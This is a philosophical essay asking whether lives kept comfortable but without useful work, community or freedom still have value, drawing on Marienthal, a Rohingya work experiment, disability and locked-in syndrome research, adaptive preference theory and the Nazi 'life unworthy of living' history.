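The political philosophers Gheaus and Herzog identify four goods that people seek in work apart from pay in *The goods of work (other than money!)*: excellence (developing skills and accomplishing something with them), social contribution (doing something useful for one's society), community (doing things together with people one meets as more or less free and equal), and social recognition. A job can provide some of these without the others. A gravedigger who works alone contributes a great deal but gets little respect, while some bankers before the 2008 crash had skill, colleagues and prestige but did nothing useful.

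Gheaus and Herzog argue for sharing these goods fairly through jobs, largely because most people have to earn a living and have little time left over. If people do not find the goods at work, they may not find them at all. Gheaus and Herzog accept that a basic income would greatly weaken this argument. The residents have no living to earn, so they could look for all four goods elsewhere.

They could find excellence elsewhere, since amateurs master the violin and discover comets. But skills also need teachers, and the facility forbids apprenticeships. Community doesn't require a job either. Gheaus and Herzog mention hobbies and civic activity. A choir is often a better place to meet as equals than a company with five layers of managers. In an essay published by IEET, the philosopher John Danaher adds that people can have community without excellence or social contribution.

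Recognition depends more on what a society admires. Societies have honoured saints, grandmothers and storytellers, though the German philosopher Axel Honneth argued that people can be recognised for their achievements only through work. A job does not guarantee respect either. Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice* reports the American philosopher Michael Sandel's view that many working people are angry because prestige goes to those who manage money instead of those who produce valuable goods. The baker's neighbours can still admire her, but the staff may see her only as someone they have to feed.

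Social contribution is the hardest to replace. People can contribute without being paid, as parents and volunteers do, but somebody has to need what they do. A keeper who meets every need therefore leaves people no way to contribute, even if he means well. If the staff asked the baker for fifty loaves a day and secretly threw them away, she would feel useful even though nobody needed her bread. The residents visited by the actor are similarly mistaken when they feel they have a friend.

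*Good Work* criticises Gheaus and Herzog for treating contribution as just one of the four goods of work. It argues that in most cases people want work, and the self-realisation it brings, only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If so, losing the chance to contribute would also take away much of the value of the other three goods. This seems right for a baker, who would take little pride in bread that would be thrown away, but it is less convincing for chess players and pure mathematicians, many of whom work extremely hard without asking whom their work helps.

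### Arendt's labour, work and action

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the German-American philosopher Hannah Arendt also divided human activity into three kinds, but different ones. Labour meets recurring bodily needs, such as hunger, so it never ends and leaves nothing behind. Work makes lasting things, such as a table or a cathedral. Action is speaking and doing things among equals, through which people show who they are and start things whose results nobody can predict. In Arendt's terms, the baker was labouring when she made bread, the mason who built her oven was working, and the baker was acting when she opposed a new tax at a town meeting.

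On this account, people do not necessarily lose anything important when others meet their needs. Greek citizens left labour to slaves and women, and thought a man was free to take part in public life only once others had met his basic needs. The residents have similar leisure, but they have lost more by having no assembly than by having their food provided. This supports the moderate reading, because action, which they have lost, differs in kind from the comforts that remain.

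Arendt feared that if machines did the labour, modern people would become "a society of laborers without labor", because they had come to define themselves by their jobs and to regard everything else as a hobby. She thought almost nothing worse could happen to them. But the danger comes from that habit, and people who still valued politics, art or worship would have something to do with their time.

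Arendt's low opinion of labour is harder to accept. Feeding a baby is labour by her definition, because the baby will be hungry again in three hours, yet many parents consider it among the most important things they ever do. The philosopher Byung-Chul Han has a different objection, that Arendt neglects contemplation and festivals, in which people stop pursuing goals. The facility also forbids festivals, so its residents have plenty of free time but can do little of what Han thinks it is for.

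### The unemployed of Marienthal

Unlike Arendt's Greeks, the people of Marienthal, a textile village south of Vienna, mostly did not use their leisure for public life. The village's only factory closed in 1930, and unemployment affected about three-quarters of the families there. According to Marcus's *Austria*, the Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer suggested studying the village to find out whether long unemployment made people apathetic or revolutionary.

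A team led by Paul Lazarsfeld worked in Marienthal from November 1931 to May 1932, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. The researchers kept records on 478 families and took the life histories of 62 people (Migrant Knowledge, 2020). They also collected meal records from 40 families and asked 80 people to write down what they did all day.

One innovation of Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel's *Marienthal* (1933) was its use of time sheets. Many of the unemployed men who filled them in could hardly account for their days. One wrote that in the meantime "midday comes around". The researchers also secretly watched people walking down the main street. About two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, while most of the women stopped once or not at all.

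Villagers had more time to read but read less. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell by about 60% between 1927 and 1930, and the party lost about a third of its local members. Weeds grew over the paths of the village park, although hundreds of unemployed people had time to look after it.

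The women had lost their wages but still had homes to run, so others still needed their work. For some of them, this was not enough. One wanted to return to the factory, and not only for the money, because "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive." She may have missed company as much as work.

The villagers had also become poor. The researchers sorted families by attitude, and those they called unbroken had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult, while those they called apathetic had 19. Hunger and worry could explain much of the apathy. The rules for unemployment relief also kept people idle. One man lost his relief for helping to fell trees in return for firewood.

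The researchers were socialists, and Clavey (2019) places their study in Austrian Marxist debates about the future of the working class. They were perhaps bound to see a cancelled party newspaper as a sign of decline. Their politics would not affect the library's records. But the Depression was hurting people all over Austria, and the team had no similar village with a working factory for comparison.

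Jahoda and colleagues later described a vicious cycle in which people with fewer opportunities want less, and so make less use of the opportunities that remain. This is a case of adaptive preference, and it could explain why villagers ignored a free library. Something similar could happen in the facility, and a visitor might then conclude that the residents had never cared about books.

In 2020 the Austrian employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed person in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that now includes Marienthal. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the scheme and found that participants had more income, had more structure in their days and felt more valued. But because participants received a wage along with the work, it is hard to tell which helped them.

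### Life in the Rohingya camps

The best evidence on this question comes from refugee camps in southern Bangladesh. About 780,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar, fled there between August and December 2017 to escape ethnic cleansing. Attempts to start returning them in 2018 and 2019 failed because no refugees volunteered to go. By 2025 the United Nations refugee agency counted more than 1.1 million Rohingya in Bangladesh, including about 150,000 who had arrived since early 2024. Worldwide, about two-thirds of refugees belong to groups that have been in exile for at least five years.

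*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) describes daily life in three of the camps just before the pandemic. Refugees could not legally take formal jobs in Bangladesh, and military checkpoints made it risky to look for informal ones. Aid agencies gave them rice, lentils and oil, and many sold some of this cheaply to buy salt and vegetables. On a typical day, a man spent three hours socialising (mostly at tea stalls), two and a half hours doing nothing, an hour and a half praying and an hour on the phone. Women spent more time praying and looking after children, and slightly less time idle.

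The refugees therefore had very little work, but they did have company, religion and their own language, which the facility restricts or takes away. About 78% of those in the study met the threshold for depression on a standard questionnaire. Idleness cannot explain all of this, because they were also poor and stateless, and almost nine in ten had lost a relative or someone from their community to the violence in Myanmar. According to PIDE's *The Psychosocial Value Of Employment Evidence From The Rohingya Refugee Camps*, when refugees are asked how others could help them, they answer, "help us go back home and give us work."

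### An experiment with work and cash

Hussam and colleagues recruited 745 refugees aged 18 to 45, about 30% of them women, who had not worked in the previous two weeks. They randomly assigned 149 camp blocks to three groups for eight weeks, and all participants in a block received the same treatment.

The 165 people in the control group received 50 taka a week, about $0.60, for answering a short survey. Another 165 received 450 taka a week for the same survey. The remaining 415 also received about 450 taka a week, but had to work for it an average of three days a week. Four times a day they walked around their block and recorded on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing. The researchers told them that aid organisations needed this information to improve their services. The work took about two and a half hours a day, and at least 98% of the workers completed it each week.

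This design separates the effect of work from the effect of income because the second and third groups received the same money and spent and saved it in similar ways. If the workers did better than the people who were just given cash, extra income cannot be the reason.

The researchers combined seven measures of mental and social well-being into an index. The table shows improvements over the control group for the index and five of the measures. The improvements in the five measures are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary.

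| Improvement over the control group | Work | Cash without work |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Stress | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Sense of control over one's life | 0.23 | 0.04 |

Work improved the index almost four times as much as cash alone, whose effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. But cash raised life satisfaction nearly as much as work did, so anyone who judges a life by the person's satisfaction with it would see little difference between the two groups.

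At the end of the study, about 74% of the workers still met the questionnaire's threshold for depression, compared with 84% of the control group. That is a large effect for eight weeks of part-time work, but the work restored only a small part of what these people had lost.

The researchers then unexpectedly offered the workers another week of work. About 70% were willing to do it for no pay (the paper's abstract gives 66%). Those who agreed could instead earn up to 200 taka, about as much as the average refugee had in savings, for answering a brief survey. Most of them, about 55% of all the workers, still chose to work for nothing.

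The workers may have hoped that this would lead to a paid job. The researchers had tried to test for such hopes by giving a random half of the participants a certificate to show other employers, but it made no difference to the workers' well-being. Six weeks later, the workers were no more likely than the cash group to have a job or to expect one. Some may still have wanted to please an organisation that had treated them well.

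Harvard Kennedy School's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* concludes that employment appears to help men more than women. Work raised the index by 0.23 among men and 0.17 among women, while cash raised it by 0.05 among men and 0.09 among women. But the study included only 223 women, and the difference between the sexes could easily be due to chance.

### Was it the work or something to do?

The experiment cannot show whether the refugees benefited from the work itself or from no longer being forced to be idle. The law and the checkpoints left people in the cash group with little to do, while the workers were occupied three days a week. No group received the same money for learning an instrument or playing in a football league. If such a group had done as well as the workers, the benefit would have come from having an absorbing activity, whether or not anyone needed it done.

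Hussam and colleagues checked whether the work helped by relieving boredom. People who had been more idle before the experiment did not benefit more, and the workers did not report fewer idle hours than the cash group. But the time records were probably too rough to settle the matter, because the workers spent two and a half hours on the job without reporting noticeably less time on anything else.

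The results on self-worth are better evidence that the work itself mattered. When the researchers asked people to rank their own value to their family from one to ten, workers ranked themselves higher than people in the cash group did, and the difference was concentrated among men. Both groups brought home the same money. A man might well think himself more valuable to his family because he had earned that money, but it is hard to see why he would think so merely because he was less bored. However, being valued for earning money is a form of recognition, and a society that did not expect men to provide for their families might also give recognition to men without jobs.

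The experiment also did not show whether the work had to be useful. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same sheets and telling only one that nobody would read the results. The baker, similarly, could be kept busy all morning without feeding her neighbours.

### Danaher's case for games

Danaher thinks people would be better off without jobs. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he defines work as activity done for economic reward and argues that the way labour markets are organised makes it bad for most people, even those who enjoy it. Employers control much of their workers' lives, jobs are becoming less secure, and pay is unfairly distributed. Work also spreads into evenings and holidays, and most employees are not engaged in their work, according to surveys. Such jobs are a poor standard for a good life, and losing one might be a relief if the income continued.

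As a replacement he proposes games, in the philosopher Bernard Suits's broad sense. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she chooses to use a club because the difficulty makes the game possible. Thomas Hurka, the perfectionist, has argued that achievements in games are valuable because they are difficult and require skill. The baker could therefore have real achievements without anyone needing her bread, perhaps by mastering a pastry that takes three days to make.

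Games are a good reply to the claim that a life without jobs must be empty, because they can supply three of the goods that Gheaus and Herzog find in work. A football team offers excellence, community and the admiration of spectators. It also offers a limited form of contribution, since ten players need their goalkeeper. But they need her only because they chose to play, and no one would be harmed if they all stopped. Even Hurka, who defends the value of games, allows that an achievement is worth more if its goal is also good, so a nurse's achievement in saving a patient is worth more than an equally skilful golfer's.

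Suits had doubts as well. At the end of his book, the Grasshopper imagines people in a utopia discovering that everything they do is a game and deciding that their lives are not worth living. James Tartaglia's essay on nihilism in Hauskeller (2025), *Philosophy and Meaning in Life Vol.6*, suggests why they might be mistaken. Tartaglia is mainly concerned with whether life as a whole has a cosmic purpose, but he points out that an activity is pointless only in relation to some goal. Striking wet matches is a pointless way to light a fire, but a comedian can do it to make people laugh. He also thinks harmless activities, such as jumping around with one's children, can be worth doing with no goal at all.

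Danaher's argument does not refute much of step 1, because he criticises paid employment and the step concerns useful work. Someone can dislike labour markets as much as he does and still think that people need to be useful. His games also need some of the supporting conditions, including other players, teachers and the freedom to make up one's own rules. The facility's residents have other players but not all of the other conditions.

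### Bostrom on purpose when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world", in which technology can do anything people want done, and do it better than they can. Losing one's job is only the first stage of redundancy. Someone without a job might plan to exercise, study and bring up her children, but a pill could keep her fit, a device could put the knowledge into her brain, and a robot might be the better parent. If she did these things only for their results, she would no longer have a reason to do them herself.

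Bostrom thinks that life could still be very good. People could have intense pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also give themselves purposes, as players of a game do, or receive them from each other. If a friend would love a scarf that you had knitted yourself, no machine can knit it for you. Traditions create similar reasons for people to do things themselves. A family that remembers its dead on a certain day each year would defeat the purpose by sending a robot in its place.

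These examples suggest that a generous keeper need not destroy all social contribution. He can take over any task that people value only for its result, such as baking bread for the hungry, but not tasks in which it matters who does them. The baker's granddaughter may want a birthday cake made by her grandmother even if the kitchen makes a better one. A community with its own customs has many such tasks, from singing at weddings to teaching a dying language. The facility's rules ban those customs, which takes away a way of being useful that people would have kept even if the staff did everything else.

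Some people want to be needed more urgently than their family and friends need them. A surgeon whose patients no longer need her may not be consoled that her family wants her at dinner. If saving lives made her life seem worthwhile, she has lost that because nobody now dies for lack of a surgeon. Few people would keep patients ill to give her a purpose. In such cases, losing needed work can be bad for the person who did it and still be an improvement overall.

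### Evidence from retirement

Millions of people already live without paid work, and many of them like it. Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov (2018) used the ages at which Americans qualify for public pensions to estimate the effects of retirement, and found that it improved health and life satisfaction. But Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis (2010) compared the United States, England and eleven other European countries, and found that people in their early sixties did worse on memory tests in countries where pension rules led more of them to retire early.

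A German study helps separate the loss of work from the loss of standing. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed people who went straight from long unemployment into retirement. Their daily lives hardly changed, since they had no job before or after, but their life satisfaction rose considerably, probably because society expects people of working age to have jobs but not pensioners. Some of the unhappiness in places like Marienthal may therefore have come from failing to meet an expectation, which a society could change without creating jobs.

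*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) distinguishes losing paid tasks from losing valued human roles, and argues that we should examine what replaces each function of work instead of just counting jobs. Many pensioners, for example, stop earning but remain useful because they look after grandchildren, run clubs or care for a sick spouse. They can also usually choose how to spend their days, and most believe they have earned their rest.

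The baker might come to see herself as retired, which would probably make her days easier. Her granddaughter, born in the facility, could not do the same at twenty, because she would have no working life to look back on. She could still be useful to her family, and she might become very good at games. But unless the rules change, she will never find out whether people outside her family could have needed her.

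## Who can judge that a life has lost its value?

The baker's granddaughter, who was born in the facility, might tell a visitor that she likes her life. The visitor may think she could have had a much better one. On the strong reading, he must also say that her survival is worth nothing, whatever she thinks of it. Disabled people often hear similar judgments about their lives from strangers, and many disagree.

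### The disability paradox

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would have thought their daily lives undesirable. The researchers concluded that quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit and on harmonious relationships with other people and the surroundings.

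These results count against the strong reading, but they fit step 2 of the objection, that valuable activities need supporting conditions. According to the researchers, people who had lost much of their physical ability could do well if they still had good relationships. Almost half of the group did not call their lives good.

Medical staff can be very poor at predicting how people will rate their lives after a severe injury. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, cites a study in which 86% of people paralysed by an injury high in the spine rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency staff thought they would give that rating if they had the same injury. Emergency staff see these patients just after the injury and rarely see them years later. Gill compiled this list of findings with Not Dead Yet, which campaigns against assisted suicide,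 so it may leave out less favourable studies.

In an extract in The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014), the British sociologist Tom Shakespeare, who is disabled himself, describes several ways people adjust. "Adaptation" means finding another way to do something, as when a paralysed person wheels to a place instead of walking there. "Coping" means gradually expecting less, so that someone who used to want a ten-mile ramble is satisfied with half a mile. "Accommodation" means learning to value other things. Only coping looks much like lowered expectations, and even then the person may really enjoy the half-mile.

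### People with locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome is among the most severe restrictions a conscious person can live with. It usually results from a brainstem stroke and leaves the patient awake and able to think but unable to speak or move her limbs. In the classic form, she communicates by blinking or moving her eyes up and down.

For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 gave answers complete enough to analyse. These 65 rated their well-being from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before the illness. The researchers counted anyone who answered 0 or higher as happy.

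| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 47 (72%) | 18 (28%) |
| Median rating | +3 | −4 |
| Would want resuscitation if their heart stopped | About half | 14% |

The sample probably makes life with the syndrome look better than it is. Patients in the worst state may not have replied, and those who gave incomplete answers had more pain than the rest. Most patients also needed a carer's help to answer, and may not have wanted to seem ungrateful. But the strong reading covers everyone in such a condition. Even if all 103 people missing from the analysis were miserable, 47 of the 168 called themselves happy, and a defender of the strong reading would have to say that all 47 were wrong.

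A better reply for the defender is that these patients had not lost their supporting conditions. About two-thirds lived at home, a similar share had a partner, and 82% were comfortable with their personal relationships. More than half had recovered some speech. Their greatest loss was in what they could do, since only 21% spent most of the day on activities they thought important. The survey is therefore good evidence that people can value a life with very little useful work, but much weaker evidence that they can value a life without company, which few of these patients had to endure.

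Patients who had lived with locked-in syndrome longer were happier, perhaps because they had adjusted. But unhappy patients may also die sooner, leaving the happier ones. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) reduced this problem by surveying members of the same association in 2007 and again in 2013. Of the 30 people who rated their lives both times, 11 gave a higher rating the second time, 10 gave the same one and 9 gave a lower one. That suggests the contentment lasts, although these 30 were a small share of the 197 people the researchers had originally written to.

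The answers about resuscitation are harder to interpret. Overall, 58% of the patients in the survey by Bruno and colleagues did not want it. A similar share of healthy respondents, 56%, said they would not wish to be kept alive with the syndrome in *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end of life issues*, which covered 3,332 people at conferences. But a patient may enjoy her life and still fear the further brain damage that a cardiac arrest can cause. Only four of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it, though euthanasia was illegal in France. In the 2007 survey by Rousseau and colleagues, 67% wanted resuscitation if they needed it.

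*Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviewed thirteen studies and found that carers and health professionals tended to rate patients' lives lower than the patients did. In the studies with data on suicidal thoughts or thoughts of euthanasia, between 27% and 68% of patients had had them. An outsider would be wrong to assume either that all these patients are happy or that none are.

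### Frankl in the camps

Most of these patients had carers who wanted them to live well. Viktor Frankl, a Viennese psychiatrist, spent more than two and a half years in Nazi camps, where the guards had no such wish. In *Man's Search for Meaning* (1946) he argued that prisoners could find meaning even there, in a task they still had to do, a person they loved, or how they bore unavoidable suffering. Marching to work before dawn, he pictured his wife so vividly that he felt he was talking to her, though he did not know whether she was alive.

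Frankl's examples mostly support the conditional reading. He describes two men who intended to kill themselves until they saw that something was waiting for them. One had a child abroad, and the other had a series of scientific books to finish. Both reasons to live lay outside the camp and depended on getting out. Frankl also tells of a fellow prisoner who dreamed that liberation would come on 30 March 1945, fell ill when that began to seem unlikely, and died of typhus on the 31st. Frankl thought the loss of hope had killed him, but a single death in a typhus epidemic is poor evidence for that.

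The literary scholar Lawrence Langer objected in *Versions of Survival* (1982) that Frankl drew a consoling lesson from the camps that many other survivors' accounts do not support. The historian Timothy Pytell pointed out that Frankl had worked out much of his theory before his deportation, so he partly found what he was looking for. Pytell also showed that Frankl spent only a few days at Auschwitz, although many of his readers think he was there far longer. Prisoners who found no meaning were perhaps also less likely to survive and write books, and Frankl himself wrote that the best of the prisoners did not return.

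Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived almost a year at Auschwitz, described prisoners so starved and exhausted that "one hesitates to call them living". Of all conscious people, they may come closest to the emptiness of the coma Nagel describes. But their guards were starving them to death, so their state does not show what would happen to people who were kept healthy. Frankl's testimony shows that at least one man found his life worth living after losing nearly everything, but it gives nobody grounds to blame those who could not.

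### When people learn to want less

A defender of the objection can reply that contented people may have stopped expecting much. This is the problem of adaptive preference, which already came up with the hermit and the library at Marienthal. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), modelled it on the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster faults how the preference changed, because the fox didn't notice the change and deceived himself about the reason for it. A fox who deliberately developed a taste for fruit on lower branches would be planning sensibly.

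Jessica Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) sets out Nussbaum's objection to this account. Most people who hope as children to become great opera singers give up that hope without ever deciding to, and are often better off for it. Nussbaum therefore considers a change in preferences a problem only if it leads people to prefer something they should not, such as staying with a violent husband.

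The economist Amartya Sen's best-known example comes from India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Widows were more malnourished than widowers and had more related illnesses. Yet only 2.5% of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of the widowers. A government that allocated doctors based on these answers would have prioritized the widowers.

Begon argues that people confuse two criticisms of such preferences. A preference may be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, or to what others owe her. The philosopher Serene Khader has pointed out that a widow who gives her food to her children may be rational if she cares about them most and expects nothing to change. But her willingness to go hungry does not reduce her claim to food.

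| Preference | Poor guide to the person's own good? | Poor guide to what others owe her? |
|---|---|---|
| A kidnap victim does not want to be freed | Yes | Yes |
| The fox does not want the grapes | Yes | No |
| A widow with no better option puts her children's food first | No | Yes |
| A captive wants to be free | No | No |

The baker could be like the widow. If she will never be released, she may do well to take up cards and stop thinking about her oven. Her contentment is then fairly good evidence about how her life is going, but it doesn't show that the government was entitled to lock her up.

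### Contentment in *Brave New World*

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state makes people content with their lives before they can prefer anything else. Technicians grow embryos in bottles and stunt the ones intended for menial work. Nurses teach babies to fear books and flowers by giving them electric shocks, and recorded voices repeat slogans to sleeping children. Adults who feel low take a drug called soma. One official says that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do."

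Elster's account does not fit these workers well. The fox once wanted the grapes, but a lift operator bred for the job has never wanted anything else, so he never deceived himself. If something is wrong with his contentment, the fault must lie in what the state withheld from him or in its reasons for making him content.

The novel gives little support to the strong reading, because its characters have some good in their lives. They enjoy sport, sex and parties, and unlike the people in Nozick's experience machine, they have real companions. The novel fits the moderate reading better. John, who grew up on a reservation in New Mexico reading Shakespeare, finds this society unbearable and claims the right to be unhappy.

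John's judgment seems to deserve more weight than the lift operator's because he has known another way of life. But Mustapha Mond, one of the ten men who run the world, has also read Shakespeare. As a young man he was a gifted physicist who chose power over exile with other scientists, and he thinks the bargain was worth it. Mill's method is to ask people who have experienced both kinds of pleasure, but John and Mond disagree. Mond is a less trustworthy judge, though, because his power depends on everyone else's contentment and he keeps the banned books in his own safe.

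### Barnes's reply

Many disability scholars object when philosophers dismiss disabled people's favourable reports about their lives as adaptive preferences, meaning preferences formed by adjusting to limited options. *Precis of The Minority Body* summarises the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's view that physical disability is neutral. It may make a particular person's life worse or better, depending on what else is true of them, but it does not do so by itself. Barnes argues that people who dismiss these reports as adaptive preferences usually commit "testimonial injustice", the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for believing someone less because of prejudice, as when the police disbelieve a witness because he is black.

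Barnes also thinks the dismissal is circular. According to the review of *The Minority Body* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she takes her opponents to call a preference adaptive if it is for something less than the best and arose because the person's options were limited. They must then know that a disabled life is worse before they can dismiss the testimony of people who say it is not. The same reasoning would let them tell a gay man that he thinks he is happy only because he has adjusted.

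Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, finds this less decisive than Barnes does. A sceptic can answer that being disabled is worse and being gay is not, so his argument applies only to disability. Barnes also argues that majorities have so often been wrong about minorities' lives that they should now listen to them more readily. Marsh replies that a contented hermit could use the same argument, although many people who trust disabled people's reports would not trust the hermit's.

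He thinks there is a better reason to believe disabled people. Everyone shares the habits of mind that might mislead them. Healthy people also get used to disappointment, illness and bereavement, and most are optimistic about their own lives. A sceptic who doubts only disabled people's reports is being selective, and if he doubted everyone's, he would have to doubt his own.

Marsh also distinguishes between judging whether one enjoys one's life and judging whether one would enjoy a different life more. A woman who has been deaf from birth can judge well whether she enjoys her life, but less well whether she would have enjoyed it more with hearing, because she has never heard anything. A hearing man who is sure that he would be miserable if he were deaf has the same difficulty. The granddaughter's report that she likes her days is thus good evidence against the strong reading, which says they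 have no value. It is weaker evidence against the moderate reading, which compares her life with one outside, because she has never lived outside.

### Telling adjustment from distortion

Begon proposes a test for deciding whose preferences should count when a society works out what everyone is owed. If someone says that an opportunity doesn't matter, we should give weight to her view only if she has had that opportunity herself. Nussbaum's approach depends on whether people value the right things, while Begon's depends only on whether they have had the chance to. Begon's example is a woman who enters a religious order and gives up material comforts, knowing she has other options and under no pressure. A woman in a patriarchal society may say she is happy with equally little, but she never had anything else to choose.

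Barnes instead distrusts preferences that result from unjust treatment by others and trusts those that result from facts about the person herself, including a disability. Begon rejects this distinction because an illness can also deprive people of important opportunities, even when no one has treated them unjustly. Severe paralysis, for example, limits what a person can try however well others treat her.

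A reasonable test of whether a person's contentment should count as evidence about her life combines Begon's question about opportunity with Barnes's concern about injustice. Has she had a real chance of what she now lacks, or of something equivalent? Has anyone with power over her shaped her answer, or could they punish her for a different one? Deaf people who sign have equivalent forms of conversation and friendship, so they do not need to have heard speech for their views on communication to count.

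Locked-in patients do well on this test. They remember their lives before the stroke and had to use those memories to answer the scale, although the carers who relayed their answers had some influence. The Bengal widows had not had good health care, and the lift operator had neither a chance of another life nor any say in his own mind. The baker and her granddaughter may both be afraid to complain to the staff who feed them, and only the baker has known life outside. A person who fails the test may still have a good life, but her contentment is weaker evidence of it, so we need other evidence.

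### Velleman on deferring to the person

J. David Velleman argues in *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999) that other people should generally accept someone's considered judgment about whether her life is worth living, because she is usually a better judge than anyone else of what more life would bring her. He adds that parts of her life can be good or bad for her simply because she likes or dislikes them, and that respect for her autonomy may require others to defer to her even when they have reason to think she is mistaken.

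Velleman defers to a person's judgment only about what is good for her. He was having chemotherapy when he heard a fellow philosopher defend smoking as a choice between living well and merely surviving, and he came to resent the assumption that only gains and losses were at stake. Following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, he says that what is good for a person is what it is rational to want for her sake. If so, her good matters only because she matters, much as a means matters only because of its end. This supports his view that her own value, which he calls dignity, is separate from how well her life goes.

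Since everyone shares this value, nobody has special authority to deny her own value. If a resident says that her days are empty, others should believe her, but they should disagree if she concludes that she is worthless, for reasons close to Raz's view that our duty is to respect people. Velleman concludes that it is wrong to end one's life merely because it has stopped being rewarding, though he says he has no settled view on assisted suicide. Many people will find this conclusion too strict, and he admits that his talk of a person's value sounds religious.

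Velleman allows that death may be justified when someone can no longer live with dignity, and compares this with burning a tattered flag out of respect. He means patients in such unbearable pain that they can hardly reason or choose, and he expects them to take part in the decision. But he also says that the patient is not the only one who can assess her dignity. This could be dangerous, because she would need protection from people who wrongly judge that she has irretrievably lost it.

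### "Life unworthy of living"

In 1920 the German jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living*. Binding argued that some lives had permanently lost all value, both for the people living them and for society. He proposed that the law permit killing three groups: the dying who asked for death, the unconscious who would wake only to misery, and people with incurable and severe intellectual disabilities, who he said had no will to live or to die. Two doctors and a lawyer would decide each case.

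Binding insisted that nobody should kill a person who wanted to live. But he let outsiders decide whether a disabled person wanted to live, and thought the occasional mistaken killing would matter little. Hoche called the patients "mentally dead" and "ballast", and calculated what it cost to keep them. Neither man treated the state of the asylums as a reason to improve them, although tens of thousands of German psychiatric patients had died of hunger and disease during the First World War.

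Ewald Meltzer, who ran an asylum in Saxony and opposed the tract, asked the parents and guardians of the children there whether they would agree to a painless end to the child's life. To his dismay, 119 of the 162 who replied said they would in at least some circumstances. Relatives who love a patient can still judge the value of her life poorly, especially when they are exhausted or ashamed.

The Nazi government began killing disabled children and adults in 1939. Under the programme later known as T4, doctors marked forms to show who should die, usually without seeing the patients, and gave great weight to whether they could work. Staff gassed about 70,000 people in 1940 and 1941, and others went on killing patients by starvation and drugs until the end of the war. Binding and Hoche's tract gave respectable arguments and a vocabulary to people who already wanted to be rid of the patients,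 though it did not cause the killings by itself. The killers ignored the limits Binding had set.

Binding and Hoche needed both the strong reading and the premise that others may end a life that has no value for the person living it. Raz and Velleman both give good reasons to reject the second premise. But a philosopher who claims that a group's lives are worth nothing supplies the first premise, and the locked-in survey shows how easily he could be wrong about them.

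### Condemning the conditions

A defender can avoid this danger by saying that the conditions in the facility deprive people of things they need, without saying that their lives lack value. Marsh quotes the writer Ellen Painter Dollar, whose brittle bones have broken many times. Dollar says the disorder "is not good", however much wisdom or love has come from living with it, but she answered no when her own headline asked whether she hated her life.

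The two judgments also lead to different actions. Improving patients' surroundings seems pointless if the fault lies in the patients, but if it lies in their conditions, someone can look for what to change. Locked-in patients who were dissatisfied with their recreation and their mobility in the community were more often unhappy, and Bruno and colleagues recommend extra help with both. In the study by Rousseau and colleagues, patients who had to rely on a yes-or-no code rated their lives lower than those who did not, although the difference was no longer clear once the researchers took suicidal thoughts into account. It would be sensible to try better communication devices.

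This approach requires the defender to give up the strong reading, because "Their survival has no value" is a claim about lives and cannot be restated as a complaint about a building. She can keep the moderate reading if she states it as a comparison with what the residents could have had. Some people will still feel insulted when a stranger tells them they are missing something important, so she has to say who decided which conditions people need.

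### Who decides what people need?

One proposal is an objective list with a threshold for each item, such as Nussbaum's ten capabilities. It protects people who have learned to expect little, such as the widows, who are entitled to health care whether or not they ask for it. It also gives a plausible answer for some groups that choose seclusion. Carthusian monks spend most of the day alone in their cells and meet mainly for worship and a weekly walk. But a man joins as an adult, has years to change his mind before his final vows, and may leave if he cannot bear the life. Like the hermit, he has the opportunity for company and does not use it.

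The list is harder to defend when a group rejects one of its items. Nussbaum hopes that people from different cultures will agree on it after reflection. Begon observes that if some never do, the list's supporters must either drop the disputed item or discount the dissenters' views as unreliable. Discounting every dissenting view would make the list impossible to challenge. Begon would discount only the views of people who have never had the opportunity in question, and she accepts that the list should change as societies come to expect better health and longer lives.

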